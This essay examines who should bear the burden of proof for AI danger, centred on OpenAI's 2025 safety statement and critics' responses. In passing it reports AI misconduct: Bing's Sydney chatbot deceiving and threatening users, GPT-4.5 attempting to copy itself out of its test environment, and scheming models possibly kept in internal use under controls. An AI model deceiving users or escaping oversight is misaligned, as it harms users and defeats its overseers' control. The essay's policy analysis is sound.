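# The burden of proof for AI danger in OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety and alignment

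## OpenAI's 2025 statement and the idea of a burden of proof

In March 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of how it means to keep its AI systems from doing harm. "Alignment" is the work of getting an AI to act on the instructions, intentions and values it is meant to follow, and misalignment is the result when that work fails. Even critics liked much of the statement, but they object to a few paragraphs about how AI progress unfolds and how much caution it calls for. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that those paragraphs put the burden of proof on people who worry about AI.

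A burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is lacking. When evidence is incomplete, as it nearly always is for the dangers of future AI, release goes ahead if the people urging caution must prove danger, but waits if developers must prove safety.

### From one leap to a series of steps

OpenAI's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. The company writes that it used to picture AGI as a "discontinuous moment", when AI would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

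OpenAI draws a different approach to safety from each picture of progress. If progress comes in one leap, people can learn little from today's systems about the one that matters, and can only practice by treating weak models as if they were much stronger. OpenAI's example is its own handling of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. The company at first withheld the full model, citing the risk of malicious use. It later released a partial version and, months afterwards, the full model. If progress comes in steps, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

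*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that speaks for its author rather than the whole institute, explains that AI forecasters usually call progress "continuous" if new results fall on the trend one would have drawn through past data. That trend can still be very steep. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and expects the world afterwards to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The essay points out that being able to predict such a change doesn't make it safe.

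That seems right, and it limits what the continuous view can establish. Lessons from the current system help with the next one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter for safety and there is enough time between them to apply the lessons. A smooth trend guarantees neither condition. OpenAI partly grants this when it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

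### What iterative deployment involves

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Before a release, OpenAI runs evaluations, often starting from a threat model (an account of who or what might cause a given harm, and how). After the release, it watches how people use and misuse the system and uses what it finds in the next round of tests and safeguards. OpenAI also claims that this approach gives society time to adapt and lets people use the technology sooner, benefits that have little to do with research.

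OpenAI had already expressed this idea in 2023, when it wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

"Deployment" can mean several things, though, with quite different risks. In a staged deployment, a developer gives a model to a small group and checks the results before widening access. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes closed from open deployment. In a closed deployment, the model stays on the developer's own computers, and the developer can switch it off. In an open deployment, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and cannot take them back. He thinks a developer can responsibly be much more aggressive with closed deployment.

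By July 2026 OpenAI was applying the term "iterative deployment" to something narrower than public release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited, monitored use of a new model by OpenAI's own staff, with the ability to pause or roll back, and cited the experience as support for iterative deployment. So a person can accept the principle and still oppose a particular public release.

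### Uncertainty, early action and unacceptable risk

OpenAI lists five principles. Four of them are layered defences, safety methods that improve as models improve, human control, and shared effort across the field. The dispute is mostly about the fifth, "embracing uncertainty". Under that heading, OpenAI writes that it treats safety as a science and learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The word "just" leaves room for theory, but OpenAI denies that theory alone can foresee every problem. It prefers small steps with constant measurement to reasoning backwards from a hypothetical end state. It also says it is wary of assuming "alignment by default", the hope that current training methods will produce well-behaved systems without special effort.

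The passage on proactive mitigation leans towards caution. "The best time to act is before risks fully materialize," OpenAI writes. Its two examples of early signs are a model that helps malicious users and a model that deceives its operator. The company aims to develop mitigations even for risks that are not yet causing harm and are far from deployment. When it can't observe a dangerous behaviour in the real world, it looks for ways to study that behaviour in secure environments, using models with restricted capabilities.

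This is a real commitment to act on incomplete evidence, but the action is mostly preparation. A company can start building a safeguard on a hunch without delaying any product. Holding back a finished model is a much bigger sacrifice, and OpenAI does not specify in the passage how much evidence it would want before doing that.

OpenAI comes closest to addressing the burden of proof when it discusses future risks. It describes risks that range from present to speculative, and from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It accepts that the risks of some future model may be "unacceptable even relative to benefits". In that case it would look for ways to reduce the risks so that people could still have the benefits. Meanwhile it would probably test the model in secure settings, and it might restrict the model to certain environments or trusted users, or release tools the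 AI had developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI does not list stopping development among these options, and it does not describe a finding that would make a risk unacceptable.

For hard trade-offs, the statement points instead to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. The version issued a month after the statement defined harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk of such harm. The framework is therefore more definite than the statement on some points, but OpenAI still judges what counts as sufficient.

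The company ends by saying it may be wrong about how progress will unfold and asking for feedback from people who disagree. Its thinking has continued to develop since then. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, called for widely mandated safety bars that developers would have to meet to continue.

### How the wording changed

OpenAI has edited the passage about caution since it first appeared. In the earlier version, which thezvi quoted at length, the discontinuous view led to treating current systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". OpenAI now writes that "safety lessons come from" treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It also changed its statement that it "didn't release" GPT-2 to say that it "initially didn't release" the model.

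The older wording of the caution sentence probably lasted only days. The page has no notice of the change, so the exact day is unknown, but Nolan was already quoting "outsized caution" on 7 March 2025. The weekly round-up *AI #106* lists Mowshowitz's essay alongside one on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released at the end of February.

The edit softens the passage. "Disproportionate" means the caution was more than the case deserved. "Outsized" is still critical, but it is closer to a description of size, and OpenAI now credits the caution with teaching something. "Initially" is more accurate, since OpenAI did eventually release GPT-2. OpenAI kept the structure of the argument, and in both versions GPT-2 is an example of the approach that went with a view of progress the company has given up. Nolan printed Brundage's objection next to the newer wording, but it is unclear which version Brundage had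 read when he objected.

### Burden, standard and default

"Burden of proof" is often shorthand for three separate things. Criminal trials and new drug approvals show the difference, because they settle all three in nearly opposite ways.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. In English-speaking countries, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is a demanding standard. If it falls short, the accused goes free, even if every juror thinks guilt is more likely than innocence.

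The burden of proof for a new drug falls on the company that wants to sell it. The company has to show, normally through controlled trials, that the drug works for a stated use and that its benefits justify its risks. Until the regulator is satisfied, the drug stays off the market, even if nobody has proved it harmful. Keeping it off the market is the default, meaning what happens while the evidence is inconclusive.

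Either way of assigning the burden of proof favors one kind of error over another. Courts would rather let some guilty people go than imprison innocent ones, and drug regulators would rather keep patients waiting for some good medicines than expose them to bad ones. A rule for AI also has to favor one kind of error, even when the danger is uncertain. thezvi argues, in response to OpenAI's first principle of embracing uncertainty, that deploying a system is a strange way to embrace uncertainty if the developer is unsure enough about whether the deployment is safe.

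Burden, standard and default can also vary independently. Someone who sues to stop a factory from polluting a river bears the burden at trial, but a judge may order the factory to stop in the meantime, on weaker evidence than the final verdict will need. The default is then a halt, even though the burden is on the objector. Knowing who bears the burden also doesn't tell you much until you know the standard. A law that puts the burden on AI developers but accepts a few pages of assurances as proof might hold up fewer releases than one that puts the burden on a regulator but requires only reasonable suspicion.

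The default also does not have to be all or nothing. While a drug awaits approval, volunteers take it under supervision, a few at first and then more, and these trials provide most of the evidence. Limited access to an AI model can provide evidence in a similar way.

### False alarms and missed dangers

People who must decide on incomplete evidence can make two kinds of mistake. They can take burdensome precautions against a danger that turns out not to exist (a false alarm), or go ahead despite a danger that turns out to be real (a missed danger). A drug regulator raises a false alarm by keeping a good medicine from patients and misses a danger by approving a harmful one.

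With a fixed body of evidence, a developer can miss fewer real dangers only by accepting more false alarms. Holding a model back only on strong proof of danger produces few false alarms but misses more real dangers, and holding back on any plausible worry does the opposite. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, and OpenAI says deployment provides it. But a developer that releases a model to find out whether it is dangerous may be releasing a dangerous model.

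Both terms describe how things turned out, not whether the decision was sensible at the time. thezvi grants that GPT-2 did no noticeable harm, but says the worries about it look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew in 2019 what the effect would be. GPT-2 is also unusual because people could check whether the worries were right. OpenAI eventually released the model, and the feared wave of misuse did not come. When a developer permanently withholds a system, or changes it heavily before release, nobody learns for certain whether the original would have caused harm. Many false alarms therefore can never be confirmed, whereas missed dangers tend to become apparent.

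### Four questions for any rule about AI danger

People who call a worry "alarmist" or a release "reckless" usually assume answers to the following questions, and the people they are arguing with often assume different ones. The questions apply equally to a company's policy, a law, or an informal habit of releasing whatever is ready.

1. **Who must supply the evidence?** It could be the developer, a regulator, or outside critics who may have no access to the model. In a trial, the people who bring the evidence are different from the people who judge it. Under OpenAI's own framework, the company does both.
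2. **Evidence of what?** Showing that a model is dangerous is a different task from showing that it is safe, and a failure to show one does not establish the other. The harm also needs naming, along with the use: a model may be safe enough for a few monitored researchers and not for the general public.
3. **How strong must it be?** A rule might ask for a plausible argument, a worrying test result, or harm that has already happened. It might also ask for more before stopping a release than before starting work on a safeguard.
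4. **What happens meanwhile?** While the evidence is inconclusive, the developer might release the model, restrict access to it, delay it, or stop training altogether.

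## The critics' reading and how well the text supports it

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release of GPT-2, objected to the section of OpenAI's statement about AGI arriving in many steps instead of one leap. In a thread on X that Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #106*, he called the bulk of the statement good but said this section rewrote the history of GPT-2. He wrote that it "feels as if" OpenAI is setting up a burden of proof under which worries count as "alarmist" and nobody acts on them without "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". Absent that evidence, the company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

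Brundage was reporting an impression, not claiming that OpenAI had adopted such a rule. Nolan's press account strengthened the charge by summarising him as saying that OpenAI was tipping towards release unless there was "incontrovertible evidence" of an "immediate danger". Incontrovertible evidence is a higher standard than overwhelming evidence, and an immediate danger is closer than an imminent one, though Nolan did print Brundage's own words further down. She also wrote that OpenAI had "essentially argued" that its old critics were right about GPT-2, and that it had traced some of the excess concern to safety and policy staff who expected AGI to emerge suddenly. OpenAI mentions neither the critics nor the staff in that section, and writes only of an approach "we took".

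### Judging caution before and after the fact

Brundage's argument depends on the difference between judging a precaution by what people knew when they took it (ex ante) and judging it by how things turned out (ex post).

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, it gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Many academic researchers thought the company was exaggerating the risk of misuse, and some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging release. Brundage grants that, in hindsight, releasing everything at once instead of in stages would probably have been fine. But he denies that it would have been responsible given the information at the time. He asks what evidence there is that the caution was excessive given what was known then, and OpenAI's statement offers none.

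He also disputes the motive, saying that none of the caution depended on thinking AGI would arrive in one jump. OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, an approach it now recommends and calls iterative deployment. This is one participant's recollection, but OpenAI's own wording supports it. The company says it held the model back because of "concerns about malicious applications", which don't depend on any view of how AGI will arrive.

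Brundage adds that the outcomes OpenAI called plausible in 2019, good and bad, did come about, though later than some people feared. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark, another OpenAI researcher at the time, looking back on the same decision. Clark draws a comparison with financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the timing right. If that holds for AI, many correct warnings will look like false alarms for a while. Mowshowitz complains in *AI #106* that people now treat a warning as discredited if the danger doesn't appear within a few months, and then use that to dismiss later warnings.

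Outcomes still matter, because forecasters who keep predicting harms that never come should lower their estimates, and people can excuse almost any precaution as "reasonable at the time" if nobody checks the results. But GPT-2 is a single case, and the precaution was a delay of some months, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI used to be too cautious in general.

### The charge of a reversed burden

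The MIRI essay is probably by Harlan Stewart, since it contains a complaint about people who use "continuous" to mean "gradual", much like one of Stewart's that Mowshowitz had printed. The essayist goes further than Brundage and objects to building the most powerful systems at all under present conditions. The essayist argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cause human extinction, the obvious course is to wait until someone knows how to prevent that. OpenAI starts from the same uncertainty and concludes that it should go ahead and learn along the way.

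The essayist takes this to imply that the only meaningful evidence about alignment comes from companies building ever stronger models. That overstates OpenAI's position, which leaves some room for theory. The essayist's stronger point is that a theory can rest on observation. One example is the principle that more intelligent minds have a strategic advantage over less intelligent ones. The evidence for it is that over the last 50,000 years, many species of large animals died out around the time humans reached their regions. People could test the principle further by building AIs smarter than themselves and competing with them, but nobody has a scientific duty to run an experiment that would probably kill everyone. It is debatable how far this history applies to AI, but it is some evidence, and gathering it didn't require releasing a model.

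The essay then compares OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty to two advertisements. In 1954 a tobacco industry committee questioned the statistics linking smoking with lung cancer. In 1997 the oil company Mobil told readers that science would probably have better answers about global warming within a decade. The Mobil comparison is closer, because OpenAI also expects to gather "a lot of evidence" while it continues the activity in question. The tobacco comparison seems unfair to me as a description of the statement, because the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence of harm, whereas OpenAI volunteers that its technology could lead to an irrecoverable loss and asks people who disagree to write in.

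Under the heading "reversed burden of proof", the essayist argues that a company that says it is building something smarter than humanity, and that this might cause extinction, should have to demonstrate that it won't. OpenAI has no solution to the alignment problem for superintelligence and hopes that AI will help find one. It writes that increased intelligence can be harnessed for this purpose, "but it's not yet proven". The essayist worries that an AI able to solve alignment may also be able to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how capable a system must be to do either, or whether AI will be able to solve alignment safely before it can cause a catastrophe.

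The essayist cites OpenAI's past writing to show that the company knows about the difficulty. In 2023 OpenAI said that its current alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they rely on people's ability to supervise the AI. Yet one method that the 2025 statement gives as an example of what might scale, using AI-written critiques to help people notice flaws, comes from a 2022 paper. These dates are weaker evidence than the essayist suggests, because a method for helping people supervise stronger models could be a first step towards fixing the problem that OpenAI described a year later. But the main complaint still holds. OpenAI admits that a central part of its plan is unproven and proceeds anyway, while giving little space to the arguments that it could fail.

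### Responding early to an exponential

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepts more of OpenAI's approach. He thinks that releasing models with proper precautions is helpful on balance for now, but he objects to treating this as a lasting rule. He writes that AI is "on an exponential", and that people who judge by the effects they can already see and refuse to respond "too early" will inevitably respond too late.

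Suppose, for example, that a harm doubles every four months and the safeguard against it takes a year to build. The harm doubles three times while engineers build the safeguard, so it ends up eight times as large. To keep it from exceeding a tolerable level, they must start by the time it reaches an eighth of that level. In general, if the tolerable level is L, the safeguard takes time T, and the harm doubles in time d, they must start by the time the harm reaches L/2^(T/d). The harm will still look small then, so anyone who judges by visible damage will call the work premature.

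The calculation depends on the harm growing exponentially, but Mowshowitz is describing exponential growth in AI generally. Capabilities can grow quickly while a particular harm stays near zero, as happened for a while after GPT-2. Some harms might also go from nothing to enormous without visibly doubling along the way, which would make waiting for effects worse than calculated. He is especially worried about what he calls phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. Whether a continuous trend would give enough warning of these changes is a separate dispute.

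He supports iterative deployment only if a developer uses it "in part to figure out when to stop". This points to a gap in OpenAI's account, which describes in detail how releases improve the next round of safeguards but says little about what result would end the releases.

Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI considers too few of the effects of releasing a model. The company describes the launch of ChatGPT as a "Rorschach test", in which people who expected continuous progress saw an opportunity to learn and people who expected a jump saw a setback for safety. He replies that the launch mainly mattered because it set off a surge of spending on language models, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. A person could regret all of that and still expect continuous progress. He adds that releases also set precedents, and that if every developer gets used to releasing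 models the moment they are ready, one company's choice affects the others.

Two of his other objections are to assumptions that OpenAI makes with little argument. The first is that AI can remain a tool under human direction. He thinks this is possible in principle, but that competition will push companies and users to remove people from decisions once people slow things down. The second is that several layers of safeguards will fail independently. If safety training fails in a very capable model, the skills that get it past one of the remaining layers will mostly get it past the rest, so he would count four further layers as perhaps one extra chance. Both objections bear on the burden of proof, because a developer that relies on these assumptions to justify a release should have to support them.

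### Four claims in one sentence

Brundage's sentence makes four claims about OpenAI's attitude: it presumes that concern is alarmist, it wants overwhelming evidence of danger, it wants evidence that the danger is imminent, and it will release models in the meantime. OpenAI's statement supports some of these claims much more than others.

OpenAI lists AI that undermines human control among the failures it worries about, and admits, "We don't even have all the questions." It also warns against assuming "alignment by default". This warning contradicts the critics' reading, because it means that good behaviour by earlier models can't establish that the next one is safe. Someone has to produce new evidence about each new system rather than presume it is safe.

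The section on AGI arriving in steps has a different tone. Its one example of caution is GPT-2, which OpenAI links to a view of AI progress it has since abandoned. In the "Rorschach test" passage, OpenAI also attributes opposition to ChatGPT's launch to a forecast it no longer shares. A reader could easily conclude that people object to releases because they have the wrong theory of AI progress. So Brundage is right about what this section implies, but the implication is about caution over releases and doesn't extend to all concern about AI, which OpenAI takes seriously elsewhere in the statement.

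I can find almost nothing in the statement to support "overwhelming". OpenAI sets no standard of proof. It says it mitigates each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today", which would allow a severe danger to get attention on fairly thin evidence. The same phrase could also give a distant danger lower priority if nobody yet knows what to do about it. OpenAI does favour measurement over reasoning from hypothetical end states. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that it makes sense to use every available tool and that he found it strange to rely less on theory. A strong preference for measurement could have some of the effect Brundage fears, because no one can measure the behaviour of a system that doesn't exist yet. But that effect would come from excluding some of the evidence, not from requiring an overwhelming amount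 of it.

The claim about imminence conflicts most directly with the text. OpenAI promises to act "before risks fully materialize", including on dangers "far from deployment". Its example of a model deceiving its operator is the sort of early sign safety researchers care about. In the same week's *AI #106*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, discussed tests in which GPT-4.5 tried to copy itself out of its environment 2% of the time. He compared the result to a tiny leak in a dam, which is a big deal even if no flood is likely next week. OpenAI's passage on early mitigation is compatible with that view.

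Still, the passage doesn't fully answer Brundage's criticism. He contrasted acting on a concern with continuing to ship, so by acting he presumably meant slowing or withholding a release, but the early action OpenAI promises is mostly preparation.

### Release as the default

The fourth claim has the best support. According to OpenAI, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety", and safe AGI requires testing systems in the real world, "beyond laboratory experiments". If real-world use is a necessary source of safety evidence, a developer that holds a model back gives up some of that evidence, so delay has a safety downside and needs a reason. A reader who accepts these premises will lean toward releasing models when the evidence is unclear, though OpenAI doesn't write that they should go out whenever that is the case.

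Other passages limit how far the text supports the critics' reading. OpenAI promises assessments before deployment as well as after, and refers to "clear deployment criteria" in its *Preparedness Framework* and in the reports it publishes with its models. It also reserves the option to restrict a model whose risks outweigh its benefits, so "just keep shipping" is wrong if it means releasing every model to everyone. In a more careful objection, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that with gradual rollouts, harmful capabilities may reach the public before anyone has fully mitigated them. Tests before release reduce that problem only to the extent that they find the capabilities.

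A commenter on the LessWrong copy of thezvi's essay argued that the passage on unacceptable risks, as written, covers AIs that are actively scheming against their developers, and not only misuse, which the commenter said most people would take it to be about. Giving a biology tool only to cancer researchers is an example of the misuse reading. On the broader reading, OpenAI would be reserving the right to keep using scheming models internally, under tight controls, for useful alignment research. The commenter took no position on whether this would be wise. OpenAI doesn't describe that scenario, so this reading is an inference, but the wording allows it.

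This default also explains how critics can find a reversed burden of proof in a document that never assigns one. When a company makes the decision itself and will go ahead unless it sees further evidence, the people who want it to stop have to supply that evidence. The *Preparedness Framework* changes this for models that reach its "High" threshold, because OpenAI must satisfy itself that the safeguards are adequate before going ahead. Below that threshold, and for dangers the framework doesn't measure, the burden stays with whoever objects.

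### Inferences from OpenAI's conduct

Some of the critics' confidence comes from what OpenAI had done before the statement. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on the long-term risks of superintelligent AI, resigned in 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Nolan reports, citing half a dozen sources, that OpenAI never gave that team the 20% of its computing power it had promised. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, said nearly half the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left.

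Critics read the statement as an excuse. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, called it "marketing". Trager had the impression that OpenAI was preparing to justify future actions that might not meet its past safety standards. The MIRI essayist thinks the company often makes decisions it would have condemned under its earlier views, and so needs to have changed its mind about something. Mowshowitz believes OpenAI releases models mainly for business reasons, and that the safety case for releasing them is currently sound but "essentially a coincidence".

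These are claims about motive, and the evidence for them is uneven. The broken promise on computing power is the most specific, but it concerns research funding, not the standard for releasing a model. The resignations show that people with inside knowledge disagreed with the company, but not that they were right. OpenAI does have a commercial interest, but its argument could still be good. I don't think any of this can settle what the statement means, but it does affect how much a reader should trust the company's judgment where the statement leaves the decision open. OpenAI's later decisions on incomplete evidence are a better test of that judgment.

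### A possible reply in the edits

OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment, and none of its staff appear to have answered Brundage in public. The closest thing to a reply may be OpenAI's changes to the page. The full thread in *AI #106* suggests that Brundage wrote before those changes. When he asked for evidence that the caution over GPT-2 was "disproportionate", he put that word in quotation marks, and it appears only in the earlier version.

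OpenAI later removed that word. It also added "initially" before "didn't release", which fits Brundage's point that the company had released GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI gave no reason for either edit, so the match could be a coincidence. It did not answer his complaint that the caution had nothing to do with expecting AGI to arrive all at once.

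## The case for learning about danger by releasing models

OpenAI has commercial reasons to treat release as the default, but people with no model to sell also want evidence before anyone restrains AI. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in unusual detail in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. They also think trying to prevent harm in advance suits AI poorly, because its risks are so hard to identify before people use it.

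OpenAI expects the transformation to start within a few years, so the company and the two academics reach a similar default from very different forecasts. Their arguments don't all rest on the same assumptions, and some fail if nobody can recover from the first serious harm.

### Failures that testers missed

In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, in its Bing search engine. In long conversations it sometimes became deceptive or aggressive, and even threatened users. Narayanan and Kapoor think the developers had not expected anyone to go past a handful of turns. Nobody had tested for this failure, though it seems obvious now.

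The flaw in their other example is harder to spot. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The test data contained that information, but hospitals don't have it yet when they need an early warning.

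*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study of how 24 AI models behave under pressure, opens by observing that people increasingly discover safety failures through real-world harm. That supports the argument, but it is also a complaint, because the people harmed usually didn't volunteer. Others may not learn much from the harm either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft patched Sydney but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

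A defender of release can reply that a system can be tested in real use without being released widely. A trial in a few hospitals would probably have exposed the sepsis tool's flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss self-driving cars, which improved by driving on real roads, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand on the last. They credit Waymo, which expanded conservatively, with better safety results than Cruise, a more aggressive rival that lost its licence. Developers still learn from this kind of deployment, but it looks more like a drug trial than the launch of ChatGPT.

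Past releases can also reduce the need for new ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that starts with real conversations from earlier models, with identifying details removed. The new model writes the next response in each conversation, and the researchers check the results for bad behaviour. The method is hardest to apply to models that use tools, because researchers may have to reconstruct the outside systems the model would have acted on. These models can also do more damage in a real trial.

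### Time to adapt

OpenAI calls the steady growth in AI's usefulness "an advantage for safety" because people can adjust to each improvement. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan give a history of cybersecurity that supports this. The internet let malicious programs spread by themselves, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Society responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools have long searched for flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone can download these tools, but defenders benefited most from them, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

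The journalist Derek Thompson doubts that this pattern will hold. His essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted Kapoor and Narayanan's. As they summarise him, AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't foresee, and could soon do so in many fields. If so, people may not encounter a mild version of a danger before the serious one. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker, unlike a company, doesn't have to reorganise its workflows before using a new tool. They expect real risks for poorly defended places such as schools, hospitals and power grids.

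Supporters of release argue that restrictions gain little time. Models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only months, so they would rather spend money on defences. But a few months can matter a lot to someone repairing a hospital's software, and supporters accept that testing before release could give defenders a head start. Releasing models in small steps helps only if society uses the opportunity to adapt, and supporters blame governments for neglecting defences.

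### The cost of delay

Holding back a model to stop a few criminals also denies it to everyone else, including people who would use it for defence. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would hide their messages. It also proposed requiring that officials have a way to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption later made online banking possible.

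Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of technological change makes this argument much weaker against a short delay than against lasting restrictions. Factories needed new layouts and new ways of working before electricity made them much more productive, and the gains were hard to see for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened. If AI's benefits also take decades to arrive, delaying a release by a few months would lose only a small part of them, though some benefits, such as help in finding software flaws, do arrive at once. A permanent licensing system, however, could slow every later step.

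### False alarms and lasting rules

Jack Clark, who later joined OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was an early supporter of regulating the training of large models, but by 2024 he had become wary of it. In the reflection on GPT-2 that Willison quotes, he says he thinks people are bad at predicting the scale and severity of AI's harms, as well as their timing. He calls this "a big problem" when people use "imagined future risks" to justify policy now.

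*GPT2 Five Years On* explains why a mistaken rule worries him so much. "Policy is a ratchet," he writes, meaning that governments seldom give back power once they have it. He therefore has doubts about licensing AI development or shutting it down worldwide. He cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning because he thinks it discouraged the building of reactors. He adds that people who believe they are saving humanity can fail to notice how unreasonable their proposals sound to others, and so provoke opposition.

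Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who also warns about AI's dangers, has made a similar complaint. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he writes that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and that a backlash was inevitable. Events in California offer some evidence of a backlash. The legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Narayanan and Kapoor say the debate over the bill united its opponents in a lasting camp.

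But governments do sometimes reverse themselves, as they did on encryption. A law would be easier to reverse if it expired unless legislators renewed it. Releases can be harder to undo than laws, since nobody can recall published weights. A missed danger can also discredit people and lead to worse rules than a false alarm would. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn that governments that neglect defences now may later have to take more burdensome and less effective measures. In another essay from 2026, Amodei worries that policy is at least a year behind AI's progress.

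Clark still wants governments to monitor AI's capabilities and effects, as he did in 2019, because monitoring would be useful whichever forecast turns out to be right.

### Probabilities without a track record

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no comparable past cases for human extinction from AI. They also argue that there is no reliable theory for calculating its probability, as there is for asteroid impacts. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and they vary widely. In a 2022 tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasting specialists. A high estimate from the experts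 (the 75th percentile, 12%) was at least 100 times a low estimate from the specialists (the 25th percentile).

A good record on ordinary questions also can't show who is right about very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does too, except that she never goes below a floor ε of 1%, so she overstates the probability of anything rarer. A standard scoring rule, the logarithmic score, penalises forecasters for giving low probabilities to things that happen. If the forecasts are spread evenly across all probabilities, the floor changes only a fraction ε of them and worsens her score by about ε each time, so the two average scores differ by about ε². Luck makes an average over N events vary by roughly √(0.1/N). Distinguishing the difference from luck therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million.

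That calculation assumes that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, much of the luck cancels out and the number of forecasts needed is much smaller, roughly 10/ε², or a hundred thousand. That is still too many to collect in practice.

Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that stating probabilities helps hold people accountable for their predictions about AI, and can complement other tools for discussing policy. A reader of the original essay made the more basic objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a forecast about something unprecedented when they assert that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction.

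Narayanan and Kapoor address the imbalance in a footnote, where they call the "burden of evidence" asymmetric. They argue that governments shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants such limits has to justify the numbers. This is a serious argument about political legitimacy, but it doesn't show that AI is less dangerous. It also has little bearing on a company's decision to release its own model. OpenAI doesn't need the public's agreement to hold back a product, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions.

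### Rules that produce evidence

Better evidence might settle the question if forecasts can't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist, and sixteen co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies.

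Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure, and unprecedented disasters have no past cases to study. Like the MIRI essayist, they note that industries have used the demand for more evidence to delay regulation. They mainly argue that governments will find it harder to get evidence if they wait for it before requiring companies to be open.

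In 2025 Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, including Narayanan, made proposals that largely meet this objection. They want governments to encourage testing before release and to make major developers tell the public more about their safety practices. They also call for closer monitoring of harm after release, and for legal protection for outside researchers who break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards in good faith. Developers would have to supply much more evidence, but in most cases they could still release a model while that evidence was inconclusive. The group also favours "if-then" plans, in which people agree beforehand on what to do if a piece of evidence appears, even if they disagree about whether it ever will. It leaves the details of those plans to later work.

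### The marginal-risk test

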